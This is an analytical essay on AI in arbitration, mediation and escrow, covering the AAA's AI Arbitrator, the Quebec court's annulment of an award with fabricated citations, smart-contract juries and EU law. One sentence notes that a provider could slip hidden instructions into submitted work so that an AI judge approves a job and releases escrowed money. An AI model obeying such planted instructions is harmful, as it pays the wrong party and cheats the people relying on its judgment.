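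Take-up is slow because both sides have to agree, and whoever still holds the money, like the homeowner, may see no reason to speed things up. But the pool of possible cases is large. Companies filed almost 12,000 cases against one another in 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *2025 AAA Annual Report*.

The service expanded in 2026 to cover commercial disputes as well as construction. As of July, it handled only claims for money and didn't offer binding arbitration in California.

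### A forecast for one side

In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a second tool, the Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and produces a simulated decision. No human arbitrator signs the decision, and it is not binding. The association suggests using the simulator to plan a case or prepare for settlement talks.

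A simulated award has the least formal authority of any tool in this section, but it could still affect a settlement. If the homeowner's simulation awards $14,000, and the same system would draft the real award, she has good reason to expect about that much from arbitration. She may then settle near that figure purely out of self-interest, as the players did when a computer's suggestion influenced the arbitrator.

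The forecast is only as good as the evidence she enters. Suppose the builder submits his contract and photographs and gets a forecast of $17,000, while the homeowner submits her repair quote and gets one of $11,500. Each has a professional-looking decision in their favour, and they are $5,500 apart. Dickinson and Hunnicutt thought that suggestions helped their players settle by correcting optimism. A forecast based on one side's evidence might do the opposite, unless the user includes the other side's best points.

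### Does the signature make the human the decider?

The human arbitrator keeps formal authority over the ruling. They may rewrite every word of the draft, and the association makes them responsible for catching the AI's errors. Real authority depends on whether the arbitrator would notice a bad draft and change it. The EU's *SCHUFA* case raised a similar question about credit scores.

Officials in several countries already review the output of algorithms, and some hardly ever change it. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to score the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can alter the score, but Eticas (2022), a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, found that they kept it in 95% of cases. In Poland, job-centre clerks could overrule a program that sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. AlgorithmWatch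 (2019) reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. It blamed the clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the process was objective.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate, but the Associated Press (2022) reported that they disagreed with it about a third of the time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what happened when a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. The workers did what human reviewers are supposed to do and were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from them.

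Judges can also resist change. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million criminal cases from Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. Their decisions changed significantly at first, but over time they returned to their old habits.

The evidence also conflicts on whether overrides improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. But in a randomised trial in Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made bail decisions less accurate, and that showing the judge the algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

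An AI's draft award may be harder for an arbitrator to depart from than a risk score was for these officials. A risk score is a single number, and a judge still has to look at the defendant and reach a decision, whereas a draft award already contains the decision and the reasons for it. An arbitrator who starts from finished reasons also loses a chance to notice a mistake. The Quebec Superior Court quoted an earlier judgment observing that people who decide cases often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down the reasons for it.

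Limited money and time also make the arbitrator more likely to accept the draft. At $400 an hour, an arbitrator would use up the entire $2,500 in just over six hours, even if the association kept nothing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with too little time to look into each proposal gives real authority to whoever makes it.

Familiarity might have a similar effect. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey it ran with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. Perhaps regular users have seen it work well, or perhaps people who trusted it from the start use it more. Either way, the people most willing to review AI drafts may also be the least suspicious of them.

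Publishing how often arbitrators change a draft would help, but it wouldn't show whether they changed the right ones. If ten of every 100 drafts are flawed, an arbitrator who corrects those ten and one who alters ten at random would both have changed 10%. The association could learn more by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many its arbitrators catch.

### The award that a Quebec court annulled

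*ARIHQ v Santé Québec* shows what can happen when the parties never agreed to an AI's involvement. A Montreal care home, Centre de Santé Osman, signed two agreements with a public health centre in August 2019 but received its first resident only in July 2022. The home wanted about C$1,225,000 for the time in between, which the health centre refused to pay.

The agreements gave the care home 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. The health centre confirmed its refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, sent the notice in August 2024. An arbitrator heard the parties for half a day in July 2025. A month later, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

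The arbitrator cited five sources in his legal analysis. One was a scholarly article that nobody could find. Three were court decisions that don't exist, and their reference numbers lead to unrelated cases. The last was an arbitration award that supposedly upheld a 30-day deadline in a contract. That award doesn't exist either, and the nearest match was a labour tribunal's decision about a 30-day deadline in a statute. He cited other cases only where he summarised the parties' arguments.

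ARIHQ and the care home asked the Superior Court to annul the award on two grounds. They first argued that a 90-day deadline unlawfully shortened the three years that Quebec law allows for bringing a claim. The court rejected this argument on 22 April 2026. A legal error by the arbitrator would not have been a reason to annul the award, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days.

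Their second argument was that the arbitrator had handed part of his job to an AI. Nobody had direct proof of this, and the health authority said the court needed expert evidence to conclude it. The judge disagreed. A civil court needs only to find something more likely than not, and he considered the conclusion inevitable because every reference was fictitious. He found that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (translated in *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026).

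That broke the agreed procedure. The parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to expect him to decide the case himself. He also had to keep his deliberations confidential, a duty meant to ensure that an award reflects the arbitrator's own opinion. The court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

The judgment still allows arbitrators considerable use of AI. They may rely on research assistants, clerks, translators and help with citations, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons. The judge saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. He added that an award with false references or AI drafting could be upheld if their use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. In his view, courts should weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the result.

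The judge's reasoning on that last point is open to question. He concluded that the breach had probably affected the outcome significantly, because checking the references might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. But the judge had just cited genuine precedent that supported the same result as the award. If the arbitrator had written the same conclusion himself and cited that precedent, the award would almost certainly have stood. The case is better understood as protecting the parties' right to have their chosen arbitrator reason through the dispute himself, whatever he concludes.

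Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI. The invented references exposed the arbitrator's reliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without them. An arbitrator who let an AI write the whole award and then replaced the bad citations would leave much less evidence, though he would have delegated just as much of the decision. As AI systems make fewer obvious mistakes, this kind of delegation will become harder to prove.

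### Would the same argument work against the AI Arbitrator?

When a ruling drafted by an AI binds the parties, they mostly have no grounds for complaint, because they agreed to the AI's role. They also agreed to let it choose the human arbitrator, so they can hardly object that they didn't pick that person themselves.

The parties were still promised that a human would review the draft. If an arbitrator signed it without reading it, the losing side could argue that this broke the agreed procedure. Law360 expected challenges to focus on such questions, including whether the human exercised independent judgment. It also expected a clear record of human oversight to reassure the courts.

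The homeowner would struggle to get that record. She hasn't seen the draft, so she can't compare it with the award. The rules bar the parties from calling the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. She may ask for copies of case documents, but the association decides which are privileged or confidential. Unless the award contains an error as blatant as an invented case, she may have nothing to show a judge.

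### The American case that ended on jurisdiction

An American court had a chance to consider the same issue a few months before the Quebec judgment, in *LaPaglia v. Valve*. A customer of the video-game company Valve accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute in 2024, and also objected that the arbitrator had combined claims without consent. According to Bloomberg Government, it was the first court case about whether AI-assisted drafting amounts to outsourcing the arbitrator's role.

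A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on the allegation. It found that it lacked jurisdiction because the case raised no question of federal law and the amount at stake fell short of the $75,000 required for a dispute between citizens of different states.

Many disputes that suit the AI Arbitrator are small, so they could face the same obstacle in federal court. A homeowner challenging a $14,000 award would probably have to go to state court, where judges' views may differ from state to state.

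She might also need better evidence than ARIHQ had. Horton doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award under American law. Her lawyer would have to show that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by letting a machine decide, and an arbitrator who cites a case that doesn't exist may still have decided the dispute himself.

### Can an AI be the only arbitrator?

The parties could also do without a human and agree that the AI's decision will be the award. Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, argue that the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute behind most American arbitration, already permits this. Arbitration rests on contract, and the parties may set their own standard of fairness. If both want a cheap and quick decision from a machine, Broyde and Mei see no need to settle whether an AI is a person before letting it arbitrate.

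Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, is less sure, and considers it questionable whether a court would enforce an award that no human had signed. She accepts that the Act tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms, but its drafters weren't thinking about robot arbitrators. The statute doesn't clearly define arbitration, though the Supreme Court has described it as a process before a neutral third party, so a court would have to decide whether a program can be one.

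The argument from consent is strongest when two companies with lawyers choose an AI after a dispute has begun. It is much weaker when a builder puts a clause naming an AI in his standard contract and the homeowner signs without noticing it. She has legally consented, but it would be a stretch to say she chose her own standard of fairness.

Individual states may try to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. In January 2026, the California Senate passed a bill to do so and sent it to the state Assembly. Horton warns that a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law, because the Supreme Court doesn't let states interfere with the basic features of arbitration. A state might have more success with rules on fairness and transparency.

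Statutes in some other countries require arbitrators to be human. In domestic cases, France's code of civil procedure allows only a natural person with full legal rights to serve as arbitrator, and Dutch law also requires a natural person. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* quotes a guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, which advises human arbitrators who use AI not to delegate legal analysis or the interpretation of facts to it if this could influence their decisions. The AI Arbitrator performs both tasks, though with the parties' agreement.

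The award may also be refused enforcement abroad, because the New York Convention lets a court refuse an award if the tribunal or the procedure departed from what the parties agreed. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Quebec provision used in *ARIHQ* closely matches this rule. The objection would be hard to make if the parties had expressly chosen an AI, and Arbitration Matters concludes that they would then have very little room to seek annulment.

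But a court can also refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy, and the parties can't remove that power by agreement. It might also decide that the Convention doesn't apply, because the treaty covers awards made by arbitrators and a program isn't one. A French builder who won such a ruling against an American supplier could then have only a contractual promise to pay, and would have to sue to enforce it.

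A human signature removes much of this uncertainty at little cost. Providers that want enforceable awards therefore have a strong reason to keep a human arbitrator, even one who rarely changes the draft.

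## What changes when the AI also holds the money or carries out the outcome?

The builder doesn't automatically get paid when an award is issued, whoever drafted it. If the homeowner ignores a $14,000 award, the builder has to go to court to enforce it. The court's review is narrow, but it gives the homeowner one more chance to stop a badly flawed ruling while she still has the money.

She loses that chance if the intermediary already holds the money. The Quebec court annulled the care home's award about eight months after the arbitrator issued it. If the disputed money had been in escrow, the holder could have returned it to the health centre on the day of the award, and the care home would have had to try to collect it from the centre.

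### Following the $20,000 through escrow

Suppose the homeowner deposits $20,000 with an AI escrow service before work begins, and the contract lets the service divide the money if she and the builder disagree. The builder finishes, uploads photographs and asks for payment. The homeowner uploads her repair quote. Based on their own repair estimates, they agree that he should get at least $11,000 and she should get back at least $2,000, so only $7,000 is in dispute.

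The AI awards $14,000 to the builder and $6,000 to the homeowner, and the money reaches both accounts within seconds. The next morning, the homeowner notices that the AI overlooked the photograph of the loose tiles by the door. If it had considered the photograph, it would have awarded the builder $11,000.

The service can't correct the payment because it no longer has the money. It can ask the builder to return $3,000, but he has already paid his tile supplier. If a lawsuit would cost her $2,000, and she has a 70% chance of winning and then an 80% chance of collecting, she can expect to recover only $1,680, so she is better off accepting the loss.

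After an ordinary award with the same mistake, the homeowner would still have had the money. She could have shown the builder the photograph and offered him $12,000 so that he wouldn't have to go to court. Escrow takes away that bargaining position as well as the court's review.

### Marketplaces and card payments

Online marketplaces have long both decided disputes and carried out the outcomes. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, Rule (2017) describes the system he helped build at eBay from 2003. The site eventually had more than 60 million disputes a year, averaging about $100 each. By 2014, software was handling over 90% of them without human intervention, according to *Colorado Lawyer*.

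A complaint began with forms that identified the problem, then moved to direct negotiation between buyer and seller. eBay or its payment company, PayPal, decided the case only if the two sides couldn't agree. Rule's slides, *Resolving Disputes on eBay and PayPal*, put amicable settlements at more than half of all cases, so software did not issue 54 million rulings a year.

The final decision was still essential. Rule's team rejected a purely facilitative system partly because some sellers already had the buyer's money and so had a reason to stall. A seller who knows that eBay can reverse the payment has more reason to negotiate.

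The team also found a way to handle appeals with little staff time. Buyers who didn't pay for what they had won received a strike, and those with too many strikes lost their accounts. eBay automatically granted every buyer's first appeal, without telling them, and staff reviewed only later ones. Since 98% of appeals were first appeals, staff had to read only a few thousand a year out of millions of cases. This works when wrongly forgiving someone does little harm, which is not true of a $20,000 escrow.

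eBay sellers who lose a case can appeal within 30 days if they have new information. In *Appeal the outcome of a case as a seller*, eBay promises a final decision, normally within 48 hours. PayPal gives sellers 10 days to appeal.

It can be hard to get anyone outside the company to review the result. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6195491*, a 2026 British case, a seller lost both her item and her money after eBay sided with the buyer. She heard first that she could appeal, then that she couldn't. The ombudsman accepted that she had lost out but had no power over the decision, because eBay's regulated payments company had only put a hold on her money, while a separate, unregulated company ran the marketplace and decided the claim.

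Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5849186* concerns a woman who sold a trailer. eBay refunded the buyer, although the ombudsman thought the trailer was probably a vehicle and so excluded from the guarantee. She said eBay also took money from another of her sales. It pursued her for the remaining debt but later refunded her. A platform that continues to control someone's income can collect far more than the disputed payment, but it can also reverse a mistake more easily than an escrow service that has paid out everything it held.

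Buyers can also ask their bank to reverse a card payment (a chargeback). Under the eBay terms quoted in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5842713*, the buyer's bank makes the final decision, and the seller must reimburse eBay unless eBay's seller protection applies. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025) forecasts 359 million chargebacks worldwide in 2029, up 37% from 2025.

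AI now helps both sides of these disputes. EcommerceBytes' *eBay June Seller Update Impacts Coins, Trading Cards, Payment Disputes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 eBay announced a tool that lets sellers answer a payment dispute with an AI-generated reply in one click. Visa has a tool that summarises merchants' documents for the bank staff who decide. A bank employee could therefore rule on an AI's summary of a defence that another AI wrote.

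### Domain names

In disputes over web addresses, deciding the case is separate from carrying out the decision. Anyone who registers a name ending in .com agrees to a policy from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain-name system. A trademark owner who wants the name must prove that it is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith.

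A panel of one or three people decides the case, and the registrar, the company that sold the name, carries out the ruling without judging the case itself. ICANN's *Draft Updates to Implement EPDP Curative Rights Recommendations* (2026) sets out the procedure, in which the registrar waits 10 business days before cancelling or transferring the name. If the registrant shows within that time that they have sued the trademark owner in an eligible court, the registrar leaves the name where it is until the lawsuit ends. The registrant can't transfer the name to someone else while the panel is considering the case, or for 15 business days afterwards.

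This procedure is quick, but the loser can still stop the transfer. The June 2026 draft adds a similar safeguard for cases brought by intergovernmental organisations. The registrant could stop the transfer by starting an arbitration in which a new panel would hear the case from the beginning.

WIPO and ICA's *Final Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025) reports over 125,000 domain name cases since 1999. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, handled a record 6,282 in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). The trademark association ECTA, which supports a new layer of appeals, points out that losers rarely go to court. This may be because most rulings are right, but also because a lawsuit may cost more than the name is worth.

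The registrar's control over names doesn't extend to money. WIPO and ICA considered whether losers should pay the winners' costs, and noted that such orders might be unenforceable unless the parties paid into escrow or posted a bond first. Their project team unanimously recommended keeping the current rule.

The complainant also chooses which organisation appoints the panel. Rule describes this as a weakness, because organisations that seem friendlier to complainants attract more cases. eBay used the same model when it built a system for reviewing car sellers' feedback, but it assigned cases to three providers in turn. The same problem would arise if builders could choose which AI escrow service their customers had to use.

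### Juries for smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. It can hold money and release it under fixed conditions, but it can't inspect physical work, such as a floor. Some systems therefore send disputes to human jurors and let the program carry out the verdict.

The best known is Kleros, which opened in 2019. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reports that it had resolved more than 1,500 disputes. eBay's 60 million disputes a year amount to about 1,500 every 13 minutes.

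*Accord* (Schuh, 2026) proposes a similar system and gives an example. A client has put 2,000 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit, into escrow for a freelance developer, and claims that the developer never delivered. The system randomly draws three jurors, each of whom has put up at least 1,000 units of collateral. They read the evidence and vote in secret. Jurors who vote with the final majority earn 7 USDC each plus a share of any penalties, and those who vote against it lose 200 units of collateral each.

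If nobody appeals within 72 hours, the ruling becomes final and the escrow program pays. The process takes about four days and costs the person who filed the case 15 USDC plus transaction fees. Successive appeals go to seven jurors, then 15, then 31.

Jurors are paid for agreeing with other jurors, whether or not they are right. This is meant to make the truth the focal point, because each juror expects the others to vote honestly. But a juror who believes the client, and expects the other two to believe the developer, risks 200 units by voting for the client. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so the claim that its jurors converged on the truth was still a conjecture.

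Larger juries help only if jurors are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. If each has only a 40% chance, those figures are 35% and 29%, so appealing to a larger jury makes a correct ruling less likely. Schuh warns that shared sources of information also reduce the benefit of adding jurors. If all 31 jurors asked the same AI model what to think, they might be little more accurate than one juror.

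Bribery is another danger. In Schuh's example, a dishonest developer could promise two of the three jurors slightly more than the 200 units each would lose if an appeal went against them. If a unit is worth a dollar, he would spend about $400 to win $2,000. The jurors could prove to him how they had voted. An appeal makes bribery more expensive, because he would need to bribe four of seven jurors, and eventually 16 of 31.

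Schuh advises using such a system only for disputes worth less than the cheapest successful attack. An incident at UMA, where holders of a digital token vote on disputed facts, shows why this limit matters. Those who hold more tokens get more votes, and in March 2025 someone with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market on the betting site Polymarket. Accord would give each juror one vote, but a rich attacker could still buy enough collateral to be drawn as a juror more often.

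### Escrow between AI agents

AI agents that buy things for their owners often pay before they receive anything. Under x402, a payment protocol from Coinbase, an agent pays for each request and then gets the response. *TessPay* (2026) argues that this suits small purchases but not expensive ones where someone should check the work before payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes another route, where the x402 payment goes into a shared escrow contract that later pays the provider.

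*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) is a draft standard for this kind of escrow. Suppose the homeowner's agent hires a design agent to draw a plan for her next kitchen. Her agent names an evaluator, which could be a person, a program or an AI, and deposits $500. Once the design agent submits the plan, only the evaluator can approve it, which sends the $500 to the design agent, or reject it, which returns the $500 to the homeowner.

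The basic standard doesn't let the evaluator divide the money. If the plan is good except for one wall, the evaluator has to award all $500 or none of it. The parties could create a separate job for each part of the work, but they would have to think of that in advance.

If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the homeowner gets a full refund, even if the design agent delivered a perfect plan. Her own agent may also serve as the evaluator, and could then keep the plan and take back the money. The standard provides "No dispute resolution or arbitration". Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes, and recommend reputation or collateral to discourage this for valuable jobs.

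The sample code published with the standard adds two more risks. It pays the evaluator's fee only for approving work, so an evaluator with a 2% fee would earn $10 by approving the plan and nothing by rejecting it. An administrator can also replace the program or change the fees on jobs that clients have already funded, and those fees can be as high as 100% of the payment. Anyone who stole the administrator's key could therefore take the money.

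Developers are already testing AI evaluators. One reported in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread that two of three models had approved a piece of work and the third had found the evidence insufficient. Their agreement fell below the developer's threshold, so the evaluator rejected the job. The provider would have been paid under a majority vote. Whoever sets the threshold decides which side loses when the models disagree, even if that choice isn't called a ruling. Another developer in the thread proposed assigning evaluators at random and making them post collateral, so that clients couldn't choose one that favored them.

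*The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further, arguing that courts are little use against AI agents, which nobody can sue, so a smart contract should serve as the agreement, the escrow holder and the court. Its example is a computing task whose completion the provider can prove mathematically. Automatic payment suits that task, but no such proof exists for a level floor or a pleasant kitchen plan. And people can often sue the company that runs the agent instead.

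*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that when several companies' agents work together, the companies agree in advance on how to resolve disputes. Otherwise each company can insist that its own agent acted correctly, and whoever lost money may not get it back.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes more ways to object. The provider posts collateral, and the program treats the work as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period by posting a matching sum. If an automated process can't settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the program then releases or confiscates the money. Errors found after the period ends affect only the provider's reputation. A homeowner who finds the loose tile a week late, or can't afford the matching sum, would have no way to recover her money within the system.

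| System | Who decides | Who executes | What the loser can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay guarantee | eBay | eBay, from the seller's balance | Appeal within 30 days with new information |
| Chargeback on an eBay sale | The buyer's bank | The bank, and then eBay, which charges the seller | Submit evidence before the bank decides |
| Domain names | A human panel | The registrar, after 10 business days | Sue, which stops the transfer |
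| Accord | Randomly drawn jurors | The escrow program | Pay for a larger jury, within 72 hours in the example |
| ERC-8183 | One evaluator | The escrow program, immediately | Nothing within the system |

### When automatic payment is worth the risk

Many small disputes would never reach a decision without these systems. Rule notes that few people will pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute. eBay offered most of its process for free because the process reduced customer service costs and kept people trading. The AI Arbitrator's $2,500 fee would be more than the amount at stake in Schuh's example, where the jury costs 15 USDC.

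Escrow also makes promises credible between people who will never meet again. The builder can buy tiles knowing that the $20,000 exists, and the homeowner knows that the builder can't disappear with it. That matters on eBay, where most buyers buy only one item from any given seller.

The risks grow with the amount of money held and with how much the contract leaves out. Suppose the program in the kitchen contract pays the builder when he uploads photographs of a finished floor. It will pay him even if the tiles are loose. A judge would ask what the parties meant, but a program can apply only the condition they wrote. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, to drain a large part of its money. Investors recovered it only because most users of the Ethereum blockchain switched to a new version of the ledger.

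An AI judge can read a contract more sensibly than a fixed program, but a provider could trick it by submitting work that contains hidden instructions to approve the job. A mediator tricked this way would make a bad suggestion, which the homeowner could refuse, but an AI that also controls the escrow would pay the provider.

If a system wrongly awards the full price in 5% of disputes over $50 purchases, the errors cost the parties an average of $2.50 per dispute, much less than the cost of a careful review. At the same error rate, the average cost for a $20,000 escrow is $1,000, so careful review is much easier to justify.

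### Limiting and undoing mistakes

The simplest safeguard is to wait before releasing the money. Suppose that two releases in every 100 are wrong by $3,000, an average loss of $60 per dispute, and that a 10-day wait lets the losers catch half of the errors. The wait saves $30 per dispute. At 10% interest a year, holding the full $20,000 for 10 days costs the two sides about $55, which is more than the wait saves. But the builder and the homeowner disagree about only $7,000. If the service pays out the other $13,000 at once, the wait costs about $19, which is less than it saves.

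For people short of cash, a delay can cost far more than the interest on the held money. eBay may hold a seller's funds for up to 90 days during a payment dispute. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5315072*, an eBay seller who needed his money for a car repair said the hold was causing him financial difficulty.

An appeal window is useful only if someone can still change the result. The losing side needs to see the reasons, have time to find any errors and be able to afford the fee. A different person or system should hear the appeal, since the same model given the same evidence will probably make the same mistake.

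A cap on each payment limits the damage from one error, but not from repeated errors. An AI that can release up to $500 per dispute could still misdirect $5 million if it made the same mistake 10,000 times before anyone noticed. A daily cap on total payments would force it to stop for the day once it reached the limit.

Splitting the keys protects against theft. The homeowner, the builder and the AI could each hold a key, with any two needed to move the money. The two people could then settle without the AI, and a thief who stole only the AI's key couldn't take anything. But if the builder fooled the AI, his key and the AI's would be enough to pay him. Human co-signers can fail too. Schuh attributes a recent wave of losses from shared treasuries to compromised signers who approved malicious payments.

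A person can also review risky payments before they go out. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for AI agents, any action that breaks the owner's rules goes into a queue for human review. If the owner doesn't respond by the deadline, normally 30 minutes, the request fails, whereas in *Intelligent AI Delegation* the payment goes through. *AESP*'s rule is much safer for a busy owner, though her agent may miss some good deals.

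When the money has gone, insurance can compensate the loser without anyone recovering the money from the winner. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) combines escrow with optional cover, for which the buyer pays a premium. If losses average $60 per dispute, the premium would have to be somewhat more than $60. Insurers can manage scattered mistakes at that price, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Before paying, the insurer also has to establish that the AI was wrong, so someone has to look at the tiles again.

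## When does the law treat a recommendation as a decision?

An escrow program that pays out $14,000 has clearly made a decision. Judges and legislators have found it harder to deal with software that only supplies a number for someone else to act on. The test under EU data protection law is now how heavily people rely on the number. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the first test is whether the procedure ends in a binding result.

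### Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The article allows such decisions only when a contract with the person requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

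The word "solely" seems to leave an easy loophole, because a company could let software do the whole assessment and then have a person, or another company, make the final choice.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. It is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the company that produced the scores.

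SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their loans. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

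The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

SCHUFA had a good formal argument, because a bank could lend to anyone it liked. But the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused consumers with insufficient scores. In December 2023, the CJEU ruled that a score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

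The CJEU was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in people's legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked. She could demand one from the bank, but banks generally don't know how the score is calculated.

In the economists' terms, the CJEU based its ruling on SCHUFA's real authority rather than the bank's formal authority. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that this conclusion depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score might therefore not be a decision if a bank gave it little weight.

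Like acceptance rates in mediation, a bank's refusal rate is only a rough measure of the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their incomes and debts. The score changed the result for only seven people. The CJEU did not attempt this calculation, and someone in OQ's position would find it hard to do.

### Could a suggested settlement be a decision?

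Suppose the kitchen is in Germany and an AI mediator suggests that the homeowner pay $14,000. No human has checked the figure, and a few thousand dollars could well affect her significantly.

Whether the mediator has processed her personal data in a relevant way depends on how it reached the figure. An estimate based on tile prices contains little information about her, but a prediction of the most she would pay, based on what she wrote in a private chat, is much more like a credit score.

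The bigger obstacle to applying Article 22 is that the homeowner has to agree to the settlement. The bank relied on OQ's score, and OQ suffered the consequences without any say. In mediation, the homeowner both relies on the suggestion and is affected by it. Article 22 protects people from decisions that others make about them, so a court would have to read it very broadly to cover a settlement she accepted herself. It probably wouldn't apply even if she accepted the figure without thinking.

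The evidence so far also does not show the near-automatic reliance that the Wiesbaden court found. In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, for example, players often played without the AI adviser or changed its suggestions.

The argument is stronger when the other side is an organisation that adopts the AI's figures as a matter of policy. Suppose the builder's insurer handles the claim, and in 98 of every 100 claims it offers exactly what the AI suggests and won't go higher. The homeowner can reject the offer and sue, but the AI has effectively set the best settlement she can get. The CJEU treated OQ's score as a decision even though she could have tried another bank.

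*SCHUFA* fits a draft arbitration award even better. The arbitrator is in the bank's position, and the homeowner, like OQ, can't refuse the result. If arbitrators signed almost every draft unchanged, a court could find that the AI had made the decision, even though a human signed it. The homeowner's explicit consent might make this lawful, but she would then have the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A company in the same dispute would have no such rights, because Article 22 protects only natural persons.

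A right to an explanation can be compatible with the secrecy that some mediation schemes need, because a mediator can reveal how it uses confidential information without revealing the information itself. The computer in Casella and colleagues' experiment did this. It would be harder for a language model, which has no short rule to display.

Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, criticised a European Commission proposal that would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

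### How the AI Act classifies dispute resolution

The AI Act allows high-risk AI systems but imposes strict requirements on them, including risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. The high-risk list includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also includes systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", meaning outside the courts.

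*Recital 61*, part of the Act's preamble, limits this to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. It says that AI can support judges, but that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this test to each kind of procedure. Arbitration generally qualifies because awards are binding, but a procedure that ends in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation does not. In a consumer dispute, the system is high-risk even if the outcome can bind only the trader.

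Under the draft guidelines, an AI system used in a binding procedure can be high-risk if it helps with the legal reasoning, even if it doesn't recommend a decision. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. Under Article 22, by contrast, a company can at least argue that human involvement takes a decision outside the rule.

| What the AI produces | Who acts on it | Is it a decision under Article 22? | Is the AI system high-risk under the draft guidelines? |
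|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer's credit score | A lender | Yes, if the lender draws strongly on it | Generally yes |
| A suggested settlement | Both parties | Probably not | Generally no |
| A draft arbitration award | An arbitrator | Possibly, if arbitrators nearly always adopt the drafts | Yes |

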